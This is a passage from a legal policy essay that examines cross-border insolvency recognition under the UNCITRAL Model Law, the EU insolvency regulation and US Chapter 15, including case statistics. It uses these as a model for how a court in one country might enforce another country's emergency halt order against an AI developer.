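Article 22 governs provisional relief and the discretionary relief that can follow recognition. The judge must be satisfied that creditors and "other interested persons, including the debtor" are adequately protected, and can attach conditions. Anyone affected by the relief can ask the court to change or end it. UNCITRAL discouraged states from limiting this protection to local creditors, since it saw no good reason to discriminate by nationality or place of business. Article 22 doesn't cover the automatic stay, so people affected by the stay have to rely on whatever exceptions and hearings B's insolvency law provides.

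A data centre owner is the obvious "interested person" in a halt, and conditions could help the owner considerably. A judge could let it keep running other customers' work, or require A to pay for the idle chips.

Article 18 requires the administrator, from the day of the application, to tell B's court promptly about any substantial change in the foreign proceeding or in his own appointment, and about any other foreign case he learns of. The court can then modify or end the relief. It can also withdraw recognition if the grounds for it were missing from the start or have since disappeared. UNCITRAL considers the duty particularly important for interim proceedings and appointments, which are the most likely to change. The same would apply to emergency halt orders. If A's authority retested the model after ten days and found it safe, B's court would need to know at once, but without a legal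 duty the authority might be slow to admit its mistake.

Finally, Article 6 lets the court refuse any action that would be "manifestly contrary" to B's public policy. The Model Law does not define public policy, because its meaning differs between countries. In some it can include any mandatory rule of national law, while many others confine it to fundamental principles such as constitutional rights. UNCITRAL added the word "manifestly" because it wants judges to use the exception rarely. A difference between insolvency systems is not enough, so B could not refuse recognition simply because A pays employees before suppliers.

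The exception applies to each action separately, so a judge can recognise the proceeding and refuse only the part of the relief that falls under the exception. Refusals since 2005 show how closely courts have followed this approach.

### The European Union's automatic version

The European Union removed the application for recognition. It adopted an insolvency regulation in 2000 and later replaced it with *Regulation (EU) 2015/848 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015). Under Article 19 of the regulation, as amended, every other member state must recognise a judgment opening insolvency proceedings as soon as it takes effect in its home state, even if it is not final. Under Article 20, a main proceeding has the same effects in the other states as in its own, "with no further formalities".

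If A and B were both member states, the stay under A's law would generally apply in B on Monday, as soon as A's court opened the proceeding and before the administrator had contacted anyone in B. If the bailiffs took the machines on Friday anyway, the supplier would have to return what it had obtained. Before opening the proceeding, A's court could also order protective measures over assets in other member states.

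However, the bank's mortgage on machines in B would be unaffected, and B's law would determine the effect on any lawsuit already pending there. A court in B could also open a secondary proceeding over the local assets if the company had an establishment in B. Automatic recognition lets the administrator exercise his powers in B, including removing assets from the country, but he cannot take coercive measures unless a court in B orders them. A halt order on this pattern would bind a data centre in B immediately, but A's officials would still need a local court order to force entry if the owner refused to let them in.

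The regulation needs no check in each country because the member states agreed on most of the answers beforehand. Under their shared rule on jurisdiction, only the courts of the COMI can open a main proceeding. The first court must examine its own jurisdiction, even if nobody raises the point, and state its grounds. The debtor or any creditor can challenge that decision in the courts of the opening state. To discourage companies from shopping for a convenient country, the presumption that the COMI is at the registered office does not apply if the company moved that office to another member state in the preceding three months. An annex lists the qualifying proceedings in each country, so courts need not argue over a general definition. Under the Model Law, by contrast, each receiving court must decide for itself where the COMI is.

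The arrangement also depends on each member state trusting that the others' courts are competent and act lawfully. *Public Policy Exception* describes this trust, and the presumption that foreign judgments are valid, as fundamental to the regulation since 2002. A member state can still refuse recognition on public policy grounds, but someone has to raise the objection after the judgment has taken effect. Each member state therefore has a direct interest in the independence of the others' courts.

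The regulation applies only to debtors whose COMI is in the EU, and it excludes banks and insurers. It does not apply in Denmark, and INSOL Europe notes that cases involving Denmark or countries outside the EU generally fall under each member state's own law. Governments that wanted halt orders to take effect instantly in each other's territory would first have to agree which authority had jurisdiction over each developer and where the developer could contest its decision. Without that agreement, they would have something closer to the Model Law, in which a local court decides on recognition in each case and the first days depend on provisional relief.

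## 2005: from petition to stay under US Chapter 15

Chapter 15 replaced section 304 for cases filed from 17 October 2005. *Managing the Chapter 15 Cross-Border Insolvency Case* (Adler, 2014), a guide for US bankruptcy judges, describes Chapter 15 as a nearly verbatim adoption of the Model Law. But Congress added its own rules on temporary relief and government regulators, and these rules bear directly on whether a similar law could halt an AI project in time.

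Suppose country B in the earlier example is the United States. A court in country A appointed the company's administrator on Monday, and he wants to stop the supplier from seizing the American machines on Friday.

### Filing the petition

The case begins when the administrator files a petition for recognition under section 1504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11, Chapter 15* (2014). Section 1509 lets him file it directly with a bankruptcy court. Section 1515 requires the same documents as the Model Law, except that Congress made an English translation of the main ones mandatory.

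American judges can be flexible about these papers. *In Re Pro-Fit International Ltd* (Bufford, 2008) concerned three related English companies that had entered administration without going to court, as English law allows. Their administrators therefore had no court order to file a copy of. Bufford, a bankruptcy judge in California, provisionally accepted notices of appointment signed by a solicitor instead. This is encouraging for a safety authority that issues a halt order without a judge's signature.

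The December 2024 edition of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure* also requires the administrator to list everyone authorised to administer the debtor's foreign proceedings, everyone against whom he wants provisional relief, and every party to pending US litigation involving the debtor. The court can excuse him from this. A safety authority might well need to be excused, because on the first day it may not know which companies are hosting the model.

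Section 1509 also largely ended the approach Salen took in 1985, when it skipped section 304 and asked an ordinary court for comity. A foreign representative now generally needs recognition from the bankruptcy court first. Once he has it, other American courts "shall grant comity or cooperation". If the bankruptcy court refuses recognition, it can stop him from seeking comity elsewhere. The main exception is that he can sue without recognition to collect money owed to the debtor. Adler explains that Congress wanted one court to control the litigation. For a halt order, the same rule would mean that a data centre owner had to fight in only one court, and that a foreign authority could not try other courts after losing.

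Congress excluded some debtors from Chapter 15, including brokerage firms, US insurers, and foreign banks with a branch or agency in the United States. Their representatives may still ask other courts for comity, much as Salen did.

### Nothing stops until a judge acts

Filing a Chapter 15 petition does not trigger an automatic stay, unlike filing a petition in an ordinary US bankruptcy, such as a reorganisation under Chapter 11. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the stay takes effect on filing, without a judge's order and whether or not creditors know about it.

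The Pro-Fit administrators filed their Chapter 15 petitions on 21 May 2008. Later that day Libra Securities, a creditor that had won its lawsuit two days earlier, obtained an order attaching two of the companies' American assets, including the royalties from their US patents. If the companies had filed under Chapter 11, the stay would already have barred the attachment.

Bufford mentions one possible way around this in a footnote. Some countries claim worldwide effect for their stays, and in 2002 an American court accepted that an Italian stay protected a debtor's property in the United States. On that reasoning, A's stay might protect the machines before any US court has recognised A's proceeding. But nobody made this argument in Pro-Fit, and an administrator who relied on it would be taking a risk.

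The automatic stay normally takes effect when a court recognises a foreign main proceeding. The Justice Department's *Chapter 15 Administration*, a manual for the officials who oversee bankruptcy cases, says recognition is mandatory if the petition meets the requirements, subject to the public-policy exception. But section 1517 also requires "notice and a hearing", which take time.

Under Rule 2002(q), the clerk must give at least 21 days' notice of the hearing by mail. The notice goes to the debtor, the people running its foreign proceedings, the parties to its US lawsuits, and anyone against whom the administrator wants provisional relief. Under Rule 1012, anyone who opposes recognition must normally respond at least seven days before the hearing. *Bankruptcy Rule Amendments Taking Effect December 1, 2026* (2026) lists no change to either rule. If the clerk posts the notices the day after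 filing, an uncontested case for a main proceeding might go like this:

| Day | Step | What creditors may not do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The administrator files the petition and asks for provisional relief | Nothing is forbidden yet |
| 1 | The clerk posts notice of the recognition hearing | Nothing is forbidden yet |
| 2 to 7 | The judge rules on provisional relief | Whatever the judge forbids |
| 15 | Last day to oppose recognition | Whatever the judge forbids |
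| 22 | Earliest ordinary hearing date | Whatever the judge forbids |
| 22 or later | The court recognises the main proceeding | Everything that section 362 forbids |

One uncontested petition, for the Kazakh lender BTA Bank, took 26 days in 2010. The court can set a shorter notice period if it hears the petition together with a request for provisional relief. The court can also take longer. Adler tells judges they may not need to hurry if they have already granted enough temporary protection, and may prefer to wait for fuller information. She also warns that post abroad is often unreliable, and suggests also giving notice by email or publication.

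Three weeks' notice gives creditors basic protection against losing rights without being heard, but an AI developer could use that time to finish a training run or copy the weights to another country.

### Relief in the gap

Lawyers call the time between the petition and the decision the gap period. Jones Day's *Foreign Representative Alert* (2013) notes that the gap can cause problems if creditors keep collecting. Section 1519 lets the judge grant much the same urgent provisional relief as the Model Law allows, such as a stay of execution.

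Section 1522 carries over the Model Law's safeguards for creditors and other interested parties, and lets the judge make the administrator post a bond.

Congress added another condition that the Model Law lacks. Under section 1519(e), the standards, procedures and limitations for an injunction apply to relief under the section. This is demanding. Someone who wants a preliminary injunction in an American court must show four things:

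- he is likely to succeed on the merits
- he is likely to suffer irreparable harm without it
- the balance of hardship favours him
- an injunction is in the public interest

He normally also has to file a separate lawsuit, called an adversary proceeding, against the people he wants to restrain.

Judges disagree about how far the rules for injunctions apply to a stay requested before recognition. The Pro-Fit administrators first asked for an injunction against Libra. At the hearing they instead asked the court to apply the ordinary automatic stay, section 362, until it decided on recognition. Libra replied that the administrators had filed no separate lawsuit and had not shown imminent harm. Judge Bufford ruled for the administrators, holding that the injunction rules apply only to requests for an injunction. He reasoned that on Libra's reading, an administrator might need a separate lawsuit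 just to question a witness, which no other chapter of the Bankruptcy Code requires. He added that in every other chapter the stay takes effect without an injunction's safeguards, so a judge should not need them to impose the same stay for a few weeks.

Bufford accepted that a request to stop creditors from executing judgments would have to meet the injunction test. Oddly, a request for the full stay, which forbids that and much more, would not have to. His best answer is that section 362 comes with exceptions, a procedure for lifting the stay, and decades of case law, all of which a judge writing an order from scratch would have to supply.

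Five years later the same court disagreed with him in *In re Worldwide Education Services, Inc.* (2013). The debtor was a dormant company that had moved its registration from Wyoming to the British Virgin Islands, where its board put it into liquidation on 31 May 2013. The liquidator filed a Chapter 15 petition on 10 June and asked two days later for a provisional stay. A trial against the company and the liquidator was due to start on 18 June, and the plaintiff called the request "nothing but a ploy" to delay it.

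The court refused the stay on 17 June. It saw no exception in section 1519(e) for relief other than injunctions, so it applied all four parts of the test. The liquidator argued that he was likely to succeed because the court would probably recognise the liquidation. The court held that he also had to prove that the company urgently needed protection. His only evidence was his own declaration, which gave no figures for the cost of the trial, and by his own account the company had no significant assets left to protect.

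The choice of test may not have changed the result in either case. The liquidator had failed to show urgency, which section 1519 requires however it is read, so he would probably have lost in Bufford's court too. The Pro-Fit administrators might well have passed the full test, since Adler writes that irreparable harm generally exists when local creditors try to enforce claims at the expense of others.

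Both decisions let an administrator obtain a provisional stay without a separate lawsuit. Jones Day's *Chapter 15 Gap Period Relief* (2019) cites several other courts that agree, including one in Illinois in 2016. The standard of proof is a harder question. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *Chapter 15 provides provisional relief in Hanjin Shipping*, foreign representatives often ask for a provisional stay instead of an injunction, which can change what they have to prove. Adler tells judges that they can also use a stay instead of an injunction.

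The dispute would matter more for halt orders than it does for bankruptcies. At the recognition stage, the receiving court does not reconsider whether the foreign authority was right. The injunction test would make the court consider much of that question in the first week, when the evidence is thinnest. A judge would have to weigh the danger of the model against the cost to the data centre, and A's authority might have to reveal secret test results to show that the danger was urgent. A legislature that copied section 1519 for AI would need to state which test it wanted.

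### What the stay forbids, and how courts enforce it

When the court recognises A's case as a main proceeding, section 1520 applies the automatic stay in section 362 without a further request. Bufford describes the stay as stopping "virtually every creditor action" to collect a debt. The supplier can't sue the company or enforce the judgment it has already won. Hollander and Graham, two American lawyers, explain that creditors also may not perfect liens or take possession of the debtor's property. The administrator can run the American part of the business and sell its assets under the rules for US bankruptcies.

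None of this is automatic in a non-main case. The representative has to ask for relief under section 1521, where Congress also applied the injunction rules to several kinds of relief. Representatives in both main and non-main cases can seek further help under section 1507, which preserves most of the old section 304 factors. Adler points out that Congress moved comity from the list of factors to the introduction, making it the central consideration. Chapter 15 therefore made the basic freeze predictable for main proceedings but left judges considerable discretion over other relief.

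The stay also binds more people than an injunction does. An injunction generally binds the parties to a lawsuit and anyone who knows about the order and acts with them. The stay attaches to the debtor's property and so, according to Bufford, applies to "the world at large". In the federal courts of the western states, an act that violates the stay is void even if the creditor had never heard of the bankruptcy. Bufford writes that ignorance helps the creditor mainly as a defence against punitive damages. A halt order would benefit from the same breadth, because a developer could move its weights to a host that the authority did not know about and so could not have named in the order.

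Courts enforce the stay by holding violators in contempt. They can impose financial penalties, reject the violator's claim in the bankruptcy and, in extreme cases, issue an injunction. Section 362(k) also entitles an individual harmed by a wilful violation to actual damages and legal costs, and sometimes punitive damages. Appeal courts have disagreed about whether a company counts as an individual, so companies often rely on contempt.

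Some of these penalties work because creditors want something from the court. A supplier owed $100 million will hesitate to risk its whole claim by seizing one machine. A data centre owner that ignored a halt order would have no such claim to lose, so the court would have to rely on fines and direct orders.

A creditor can ask the court to lift the stay for "cause", which includes inadequate protection of its interest in the property. The court can also do so if the debtor has no equity in the property and does not need it for an effective reorganisation. Secured creditors use these rules most. Suppose the bank is owed $100 million and has a mortgage on the American machines, which are worth $50 million. The company has no equity in them, but its business cannot run without them, so the bank would probably lose on the second ground while a rescue was still possible. It could argue instead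 that the machines lose value every month. The court might then let the company keep them if it made regular payments to the bank.

A data centre owner could make a similar argument about idle chips, and a developer could ask for permission to resume after fixing the fault. The order would stay in force unless they persuaded the court to change it. This is probably the most useful feature of the stay for AI emergencies, although Chapter 15 provides it only once a judge has acted.

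### Worldwide in Chapter 11, mostly local in Chapter 15

A Chapter 11 filing creates an "estate" of all the debtor's property, wherever it is. The stay protects this estate, so American courts treat the stay as binding worldwide, even where it conflicts with local law. In practice, these courts can punish a foreign creditor only if it has assets within their reach or has filed a claim in the American case. Hollander and Graham note that foreign courts are often reluctant to enforce American contempt orders.

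Chapter 15 creates no estate, and section 1520 applies the stay to "the debtor" and to its property within the United States. That wording leaves open whether the stay protects the debtor itself everywhere or only in the United States. Judge Peck had to decide this in the 2010 BTA Bank case, in *Memorandum Decision Denying Motion of Foreign Representative for Contempt*.

BTA Bank had borrowed $20 million from BIC-BRED, the Swiss branch of a French bank, to finance an entertainment complex in Moscow. BTA defaulted in 2009 and began a reorganisation in Kazakhstan, while BIC-BRED began an arbitration against it in Geneva. Peck recognised the Kazakh proceeding on 2 March 2010. His order, largely drafted by BTA's lawyers, said the stay protected BTA "worldwide". In July BTA's representative asked him to hold BIC-BRED in contempt for continuing the arbitration.

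Peck refused. He admitted that the grammar of section 1520 gave some support to BTA's reading, but thought the consequences would be absurd. Even the court in Kazakhstan would have needed the New York court's permission before doing anything that affected BTA, and the New York court would have had to handle disputes that had almost nothing to do with the United States. He held that the stay protects the debtor within the United States for all purposes, but can reach a foreign proceeding only where necessary to protect the debtor's American property. Swiss law governed the loan and the Geneva arbitration had no bearing on American property, so BIC-BRED had not violated the stay. Peck added that a contempt order would probably have been unenforceable, because BIC-BRED had no offices, staff or business in the United States.

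An AI rule with the same reach would cover the data centre in B but not the one in C, so A would have to apply for recognition in every country where the model might run. Even within B, the Chapter 15 wording would fit poorly, because it protects the debtor's property and the developer in the example only rents its chips. The weights are also a problem, because section 1502 relies on other law to decide where intangible property is located. A halt statute would work better if it covered activities, such as training or copying the model, and anyone who carries them out in B.

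A developer might also try to use the worldwide Chapter 11 stay against a government. According to the law firm Shumaker, a Canadian-owned company, Kumtor, did this after Kyrgyzstan passed a law that let its president seize the company's gold mines. The government said it wanted security for $3 billion in environmental claims and $350 million in taxes. Kumtor filed for Chapter 11 in New York, which triggered the stay, and asked the court for an order clarifying its effect. An AI company facing a halt order at home could try the same thing if it had some property in the United States.

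### Regulators can act despite the stay

Section 362(b)(4) would be an obstacle for such a company. This exception to the stay lets a "governmental unit" start or continue proceedings to enforce its police or regulatory power, and enforce any resulting judgment except one for money. An environmental agency could therefore order a bankrupt factory to stop dumping waste and sue it for a fine, but would have to wait with the other creditors to collect it.

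The Bankruptcy Code counts foreign states as governmental units. In a case like Kumtor's, much would depend on whether the court believed the foreign government was protecting the public or trying to get money and property. A halt order that required no payment and took no assets would have a good chance of qualifying.

The exception also covers any organisation exercising authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress has therefore already stopped companies from using bankruptcy to hold off one international arms control body, and it could add an AI inspectorate to the same exception.

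Congress extended this protection to discretionary relief under Chapter 15. Under section 1519(d), a judge may not enjoin "a police or regulatory act of a governmental unit" while the petition is pending, and section 1521(d) applies the same rule to relief after recognition. Both sections also protect criminal proceedings. The automatic stay has a similar exception, so if an American safety regulator ordered a bankrupt foreign developer to shut down its servers in the United States, the developer's administrator could not use Chapter 15 to keep them running, even if the shutdown destroyed most of the company's value.

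These provisions remove an obstacle for A's safety authority, but only a new statute could give it power in the United States.

Chapter 15 lets a judge restrain private creditors on behalf of a foreign proceeding but forbids the judge to restrain governments exercising regulatory power. It therefore offers such a statute a precedent for halting a private developer, but not for halting a project that B's own government runs or has ordered to continue. Countries that wanted to cover those projects would probably need a treaty. Section 1503 already provides that a US treaty obligation prevails wherever it conflicts with Chapter 15.

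## 2005 to 2026: how often courts grant, narrow or refuse recognition

American courts recognise nearly every foreign bankruptcy they rule on. Jones Day, in *U.S. Bankruptcy Court Denies Chapter 15 Recognition of Maltese Liquidation* (2026), calls recognition "almost routine", and three studies put the success rate at 95 percent or more. But applicants who faced determined opposition succeeded much less often, and judges have been more willing to limit the relief that follows recognition than to refuse recognition.

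### Three counts of the cases

Westbrook's *An Empirical Look at Chapter 15* examines the electronic court file of every Chapter 15 case up to 18 February 2010. Of the 253 cases with a clear result, courts recognised 237 as main proceedings and 4 as non-main, and refused recognition in 12. Westbrook worked on the Model Law and wanted it to succeed, but he counted every case rather than a sample.

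Mevorach collected 195 company cases from the United States and seven other countries, using legal databases, trustees' websites and the help of local lawyers. Courts granted recognition in 186 of them. The other nine were all American, but in two of these the parties had agreed to drop the petition, and in a third the judge gave the receiver 60 days to file proper papers. The seven other countries supplied only 49 cases, so their 100% recognition rate is weak evidence. That rate also leaves out a refusal by an English court, which declined to recognise an American receivership of Stanford International Bank. The court did recognise the same company's Antiguan liquidation, so Mevorach counted the case as a success.

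In *When Deference Makes a Difference*, Weinberg Crocco (2019) randomly sampled American company cases filed between 2010 and 2015, when judges had some years of experience with Chapter 15. He counted a corporate group as one case, whereas Westbrook counted each company's filing separately. Courts recognised 128 of the 129 proceedings, all but two of them as main.

| Study | Cases | Recognised | Not recognised |
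|---|---|---|---|
| Westbrook | All US filings to February 2010 with a clear result: 253 | 241 (95%) | 12 |
| Mevorach | Eight countries, to the end of 2010: 195 | 186 (95%) | 9 |
| Weinberg Crocco | Sample of US company cases filed 2010 to 2015: 129 | 128 (99%) | 1 |

### Cases that never reach a ruling

A foreign representative who expects to lose can withdraw, and a withdrawn petition does not count as a refusal. Westbrook found 42 more cases that showed some activity but had no ruling on recognition. In 35 of them, the applicant had dropped the petition. Westbrook thinks most of these ended in a settlement, and calculates that even if they were all counted as refusals, courts would have turned down at most 19 percent of applications. Weinberg Crocco left out four cases that ended before a ruling on recognition. Counting all four as failures would lower his recognition rate from 99 percent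 to 96 percent.

Other weak cases never reach a court. In Westbrook's data, fewer liquidators from offshore havens appear to have applied for recognition after a New York judge refused it in two Cayman Islands cases in 2007. Lawyers learn which cases judges will accept and advise clients accordingly, which partly explains a high success rate.

Creditors or other parties filed objections or motions in 61 of the 129 cases in Weinberg Crocco's sample, so slightly more than half went unopposed. His count slightly understates opposition because it leaves out objections that creditors withdrew before the judge ruled. Most of these disputes seem to have been about relief. Mevorach recorded objections, appeals or other obstacles to recognition itself in only 27 of the 186 successful cases.

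Westbrook considers COMI more interesting to professors than important in practice, since a serious argument about it arose in only 24 of his 253 cases. But courts clearly accepted the argument in 11 of those 24, so a foreign representative who had to fight over COMI seems to have lost nearly half the time. Some of the 11 were sister companies with the same facts, which makes the number of independent cases smaller still. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would probably contest every halt order, so these 24 cases are a better guide for AI than the other 229.

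### Recognition is easy, relief is negotiable

Westbrook describes recognition as "fast and easy" and relief as "highly dependent on circumstances". In the *RHTC* case, for example, a Pennsylvania court readily recognised Canadian proceedings over a Canadian parent and its American subsidiary. The Canadian side then asked the court to dismiss a separate bankruptcy case that American creditors had started against the subsidiary. The judge refused because a large claim from within the group might have taken much of what those creditors were due. The judge also wanted to know more about some transfers to insiders.

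Judges still rarely refuse relief outright. Among Weinberg Crocco's 128 recognised cases, they denied some of the discretionary relief in six (4.69 percent), and only three of those denials were based on the substance of the request. In one of the three, the liquidators of an Irish bank wanted Yahoo to hand over someone's emails, which an American privacy statute prohibited. Judges attached limits or conditions in 48 cases (37.5 percent), usually by exempting particular creditors or lawsuits from the stay. In 77 cases, the representative received all the relief requested without conditions. Before recognition, judges granted provisional relief in 60 cases and denied it in one.

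Going by Weinberg Crocco's figures, judges imposed limits in 34 of 60 opposed cases but in only 14 of 68 unopposed ones. Part of that gap comes from his definitions, since a creditor's successful motion to lift the stay counts both as opposition and as a limit. He also found that American objectors did no better than foreign ones, which is evidence against favouritism, but only six cases had exclusively foreign objectors.

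Jeremy Leong, who studied 94 Chapter 15 cases filed up to June 2009, was much harsher, concluding that the United States was hypocritical in claiming to practise modified universalism. According to Weinberg Crocco, Leong found that courts ordered turnover, which entrusts local assets to the foreign representative, in only 9 percent of cases, often on condition that the foreign court protect American creditors or apply American law. Mevorach, who worked from a 2010 draft of the same study, reports that Leong found strongly universalist relief in about half the cases. The two figures may measure different things, since on Mevorach's account Leong's category also included foreign restructuring schemes that provided for the distribution of assets.

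Westbrook replied in 2013, after reviewing 591 filings. He pointed out that the parties often settle matters after the first clash in court, so assets may go abroad without a further order. Weinberg Crocco adds that Leong treated almost any request for relief as a request for turnover, and the lack of an order as a refusal. Many representatives do not want to move assets. About half the cases in Weinberg Crocco's sample involved lawsuits already under way in the United States, and in 22 the representative received only the automatic effects of recognition. In 31 cases (24 percent), judges entrusted the distribution of American assets to the representative, the form of turnover that matters most to the universalists.

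Courts do impose the conditions Leong noticed, though the critics are right that his percentage uses the wrong denominator. In the *ROL Manufacturing* case, which Mevorach describes, an American judge let a Canadian representative distribute the assets only under an agreement that certain American creditors would be paid according to American priorities. A safety authority could expect similar bargaining if it asked a court in country B for a developer's weights or records. A plain order to stop training is closer to the automatic stay and should be easier to get.

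### Refusals because the debtor's real home was elsewhere

Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns had their registered offices in the Cayman Islands and went into liquidation there in 2007. Their liquidators asked a New York court for recognition, and Judge Burton Lifland refused, although nobody had opposed the request. Judging by the petition, the funds did all their important work in the United States, so their COMI could not be in the Cayman Islands. They also had no real business there, so the case did not qualify as non-main either. A higher court upheld the decision in 2008, and American judges have generally followed it since.

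The insurer British American had customers across the Caribbean and insolvency proceedings in more than one country. A Florida court refused to recognise the Bahamian proceeding because the insurer did almost nothing in the Bahamas and a management company in Trinidad ran nearly all of its operations. The court was willing to recognise a proceeding in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines as non-main, since the insurer had employees, accounts and policyholders there.

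*Tradex Swiss* is closer to a halt order, because the Swiss banking authorities had brought the proceeding. A Massachusetts court accepted it as a foreign proceeding but recognised it only as non-main, because it found that the company did most of its trading from Massachusetts. An authority in country A could get the same result if it regulated a developer that had its licence in A and its engineers in B. B's court would accept the order as genuine, but the developer's work in B would not stop automatically.

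American judges also determine the COMI as of the date of the Chapter 15 petition, rather than the earlier date UNCITRAL recommends, because Congress wrote the test in the present tense. By then the liquidator's own work may be the only activity left, and if there has been enough of it, the COMI can move to the country of the liquidation. In *Creative Finance*, the one refusal in Weinberg Crocco's sample, the companies had gone into liquidation in the British Virgin Islands to avoid paying a $5 million English judgment. The New York judge called this "the most blatant effort to hinder, delay and defraud a creditor" he had seen, but he refused recognition because the liquidator had done too little to move the COMI there. He declined to use the public-policy exception because American debtors sometimes behave just as badly.

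Under this timing rule, a developer could respond to a halt order by moving its headquarters before A's lawyers reached a court in B. A halt statute would work better if it used the developer's location on the day of the order, or some months earlier.

### A breached stay and the public-policy exception

The *Gold & Honey* case began with two Chapter 11 filings in the United States, which triggered the worldwide American stay. A secured creditor nevertheless obtained a receivership over property in Israel, and the receiver then applied for recognition under Chapter 15. The court refused in 2009 because the receivership mainly served a single creditor and so was not collective, and because the creditor had violated the stay to get it, which made recognition contrary to public policy. Mevorach thinks this is the only one of the nine failed applications she identifies that could be called territorialist.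 Yet the same judge confined the American cases to American assets and left the Israeli property to the Israeli courts, which were better placed to apply Israeli law.

Courts more often use public policy to limit relief after they have recognised a proceeding. *Qimonda* concerned a German chip maker with many American patents. In 2009, as Mevorach reports, the American court deferred to German law on the company's unfinished contracts, although some creditors would be worse off. But after an appeal, the same court decided in 2011 that companies licensed to use the American patents must keep their protection under American law, and that removing it would be manifestly contrary to public policy. A federal appeal court upheld the result in 2013, relying on the judge's duty to protect creditors and other interested parties. The German insolvency proceeding remained recognised throughout.

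Objectors in Weinberg Crocco's sample often invoked public policy, but they persuaded a judge only once, in *Vitro*. Vitro was a Mexican company whose reorganisation plan wiped out its noteholders' claims against subsidiaries that were not bankrupt. Other companies in Vitro's group held more than half of the claims voted in favour of the plan. In 2012 a Texas court refused to enforce the plan, holding that protecting claims against third parties is a fundamental American policy. An appeal court agreed that the Texas court had been entitled to refuse.

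*Vitro* should be read alongside two decisions by a New York judge that went the other way. In *Metcalfe*, two years before *Vitro*, the judge enforced Canadian releases of third parties that an American court probably could not have granted itself. In 2018 the judge enforced a scheme for the satellite company Avanti, distinguishing *Vitro* because every creditor who voted had supported the scheme and none of the necessary votes came from insiders. A difference between American and foreign law was not enough to defeat a plan, but an unfair vote made it much more vulnerable. For a safety authority, this suggests that the hearing it gives the developer at home may matter more abroad than how closely its rules resemble those of country B.

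### The Texas refusals and the rulings that followed

Chapter 15 had been in force for almost twenty years when Judge Alfredo Pérez of Houston refused recognition in two cases within six months. *In re Geden Holdings, Ltd* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2025) concerned a holding company registered in Malta in 2002 that owned a fleet of ships through subsidiaries. A Maltese court ordered its liquidation in 2017. The first liquidator resigned the next year because the former managers and shareholders would not cooperate or pay, and the company had no liquidator again until December 2023.

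The new liquidator, Reuben Balzan, filed his American petition in April 2025, and the shipping company Advantage Award objected. Geden's registered office was in Malta, but Pérez held that the presumption that a company's COMI is at its registered office is for easy cases and does not suit a serious dispute. He therefore looked at what Balzan had done in Malta. Balzan testified that he had paid no taxes, called no creditors' meetings and contacted none of the former officers. Pérez praised his good faith but found neither a COMI nor an establishment in Malta. He gave little weight to one creditor's support for Balzan because that creditor was paying Balzan's lawyers.

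Pérez added that he would have had to check these points even if nobody had objected. Balzan appealed and asked for protection during the appeal. Pérez refused that protection in *In re Geden Holdings, Ltd* (2026), partly because there was no evidence that Geden had any assets in the United States.

*Siu-Fung*, decided in February 2026, involved a group of ceramics companies in liquidation in Hong Kong since 2000 and their former chairman, Siu-Fung Seigfried Lee, whose creditors had made him bankrupt there. Lee had moved to California in 2016. Jones Day's *Texas Bankruptcy Court Adopts Barnet Rule* (2026) recounts that Pérez refused to recognise Lee's bankruptcy because by the petition date he had neither his centre of main interests nor an establishment in Hong Kong. Pérez refused to recognise the companies' liquidation on a different ground, holding that a foreign debtor must have a home,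 a place of business or some property in the United States before it can use Chapter 15. One of the liquidators had sent his American lawyers $1,200 to meet this requirement, but he did so nine months after filing, and the money was not the companies' own.

The requirement comes from the general part of the Bankruptcy Code, and the Model Law has nothing like it. A federal appeal court in New York applied it to Chapter 15 in 2013, another appeal court rejected that reading in 2024, and a Rhode Island judge agreed with the second court in March 2026. The requirement rarely keeps anyone out, because courts routinely accept that a lawyer's retainer paid into an American account before the petition satisfies it (DLA Piper, 2026). A strict version would do more harm for AI, because an authority might want an order in country B before the developer had copied anything there. A court that required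 the weights or the chips to be in B already would have to refuse the request.

Potter and Jericho (2026), in *3 Chapter 15 Rulings in 4 Days*, see no reason for alarm in the Texas decisions and describe three more from May 2026. A Massachusetts judge refused to recognise the Russian bankruptcy of Alexander Zheleznyak, a co-founder of a failed bank, who had left Russia in 2016 and now lived near Boston. A Delaware judge recognised the Canadian restructuring of Cannabist, whose American subsidiaries grow and sell cannabis in breach of federal law. A bank had objected on public-policy grounds but negotiated an order that preserved its right to argue the point later, so the ruling leaves that question largely open. In Houston, another judge froze more than $17.5 million for a Mexican company, DEMAR, while he considered whether to recognise its bankruptcy.

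Among recent cases, the most suggestive for halt orders began in January 2026, when the attorney general of the British Virgin Islands applied to liquidate companies linked to the Prince Group, a business empire accused of running forced-labour compounds and online fraud. A judge there appointed provisional liquidators in the public interest, without first hearing the companies. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, later recognised the proceedings as main. It overruled an objection from a man who claimed to be the director of most of the companies. He had argued that nobody alleged the companies were insolvent, and that the liquidators' role was to investigate and preserve assets.

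A court can therefore recognise a proceeding that a foreign government started for public reasons, against companies that may be able to pay their debts. This proceeding still resembled an insolvency case, because the liquidators took control of all the companies' property to compensate victims. The American government had also charged the group's leader and imposed sanctions on most of the companies. A foreign halt order against a developer that the American government admired would be a much harder case.

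### Universalists and territorialists after two decades

In the United States, at least, courts rarely refuse recognition, although LoPucki expected judges to refuse cooperation often. Most refusals involve companies with little real connection to the country where they went bankrupt. Judges also do not seem to insist on reciprocity. Weinberg Crocco found that they denied relief no more often to debtors from countries that had not adopted the Model Law.

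The evidence is more mixed on whether judges use their discretion to protect local creditors, as territorialists expected. Judges rarely deny relief, but they narrow it in more than a third of cases. Few cases show what they would do when a local creditor stands to lose badly. In *Atlas Shipping*, for instance, a New York judge released money that creditors had attached and sent it to a bankruptcy in Denmark, but no American creditor was involved. A New York judge today would almost certainly recognise the bankruptcy of the Mexican company with $10 million in a local account, and would probably send most of the money to Mexico. The American supplier might still negotiate a better share than Mexican law allows, as the creditors in *ROL Manufacturing* did.

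LoPucki's warning that companies would choose their own home has proved more accurate. In 2026 two British affiliates of New Fortress Energy, a company based in New York, asked the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York to enforce debt-cutting plans approved in the United Kingdom. One of the affiliates had existed only since April of that year. Nobody objected, and the court granted the request. Geden, which had been on the Maltese register for more than twenty years, lost after an opponent made the judge look closely. Creditors who like the chosen forum have no reason to object, but a data centre owner facing a foreign halt order would have strong reason to. These studies contain few cases in which a judge had to harm a local business for the sake of a foreign proceeding.

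## 2016 to 2026: how fast recognition comes

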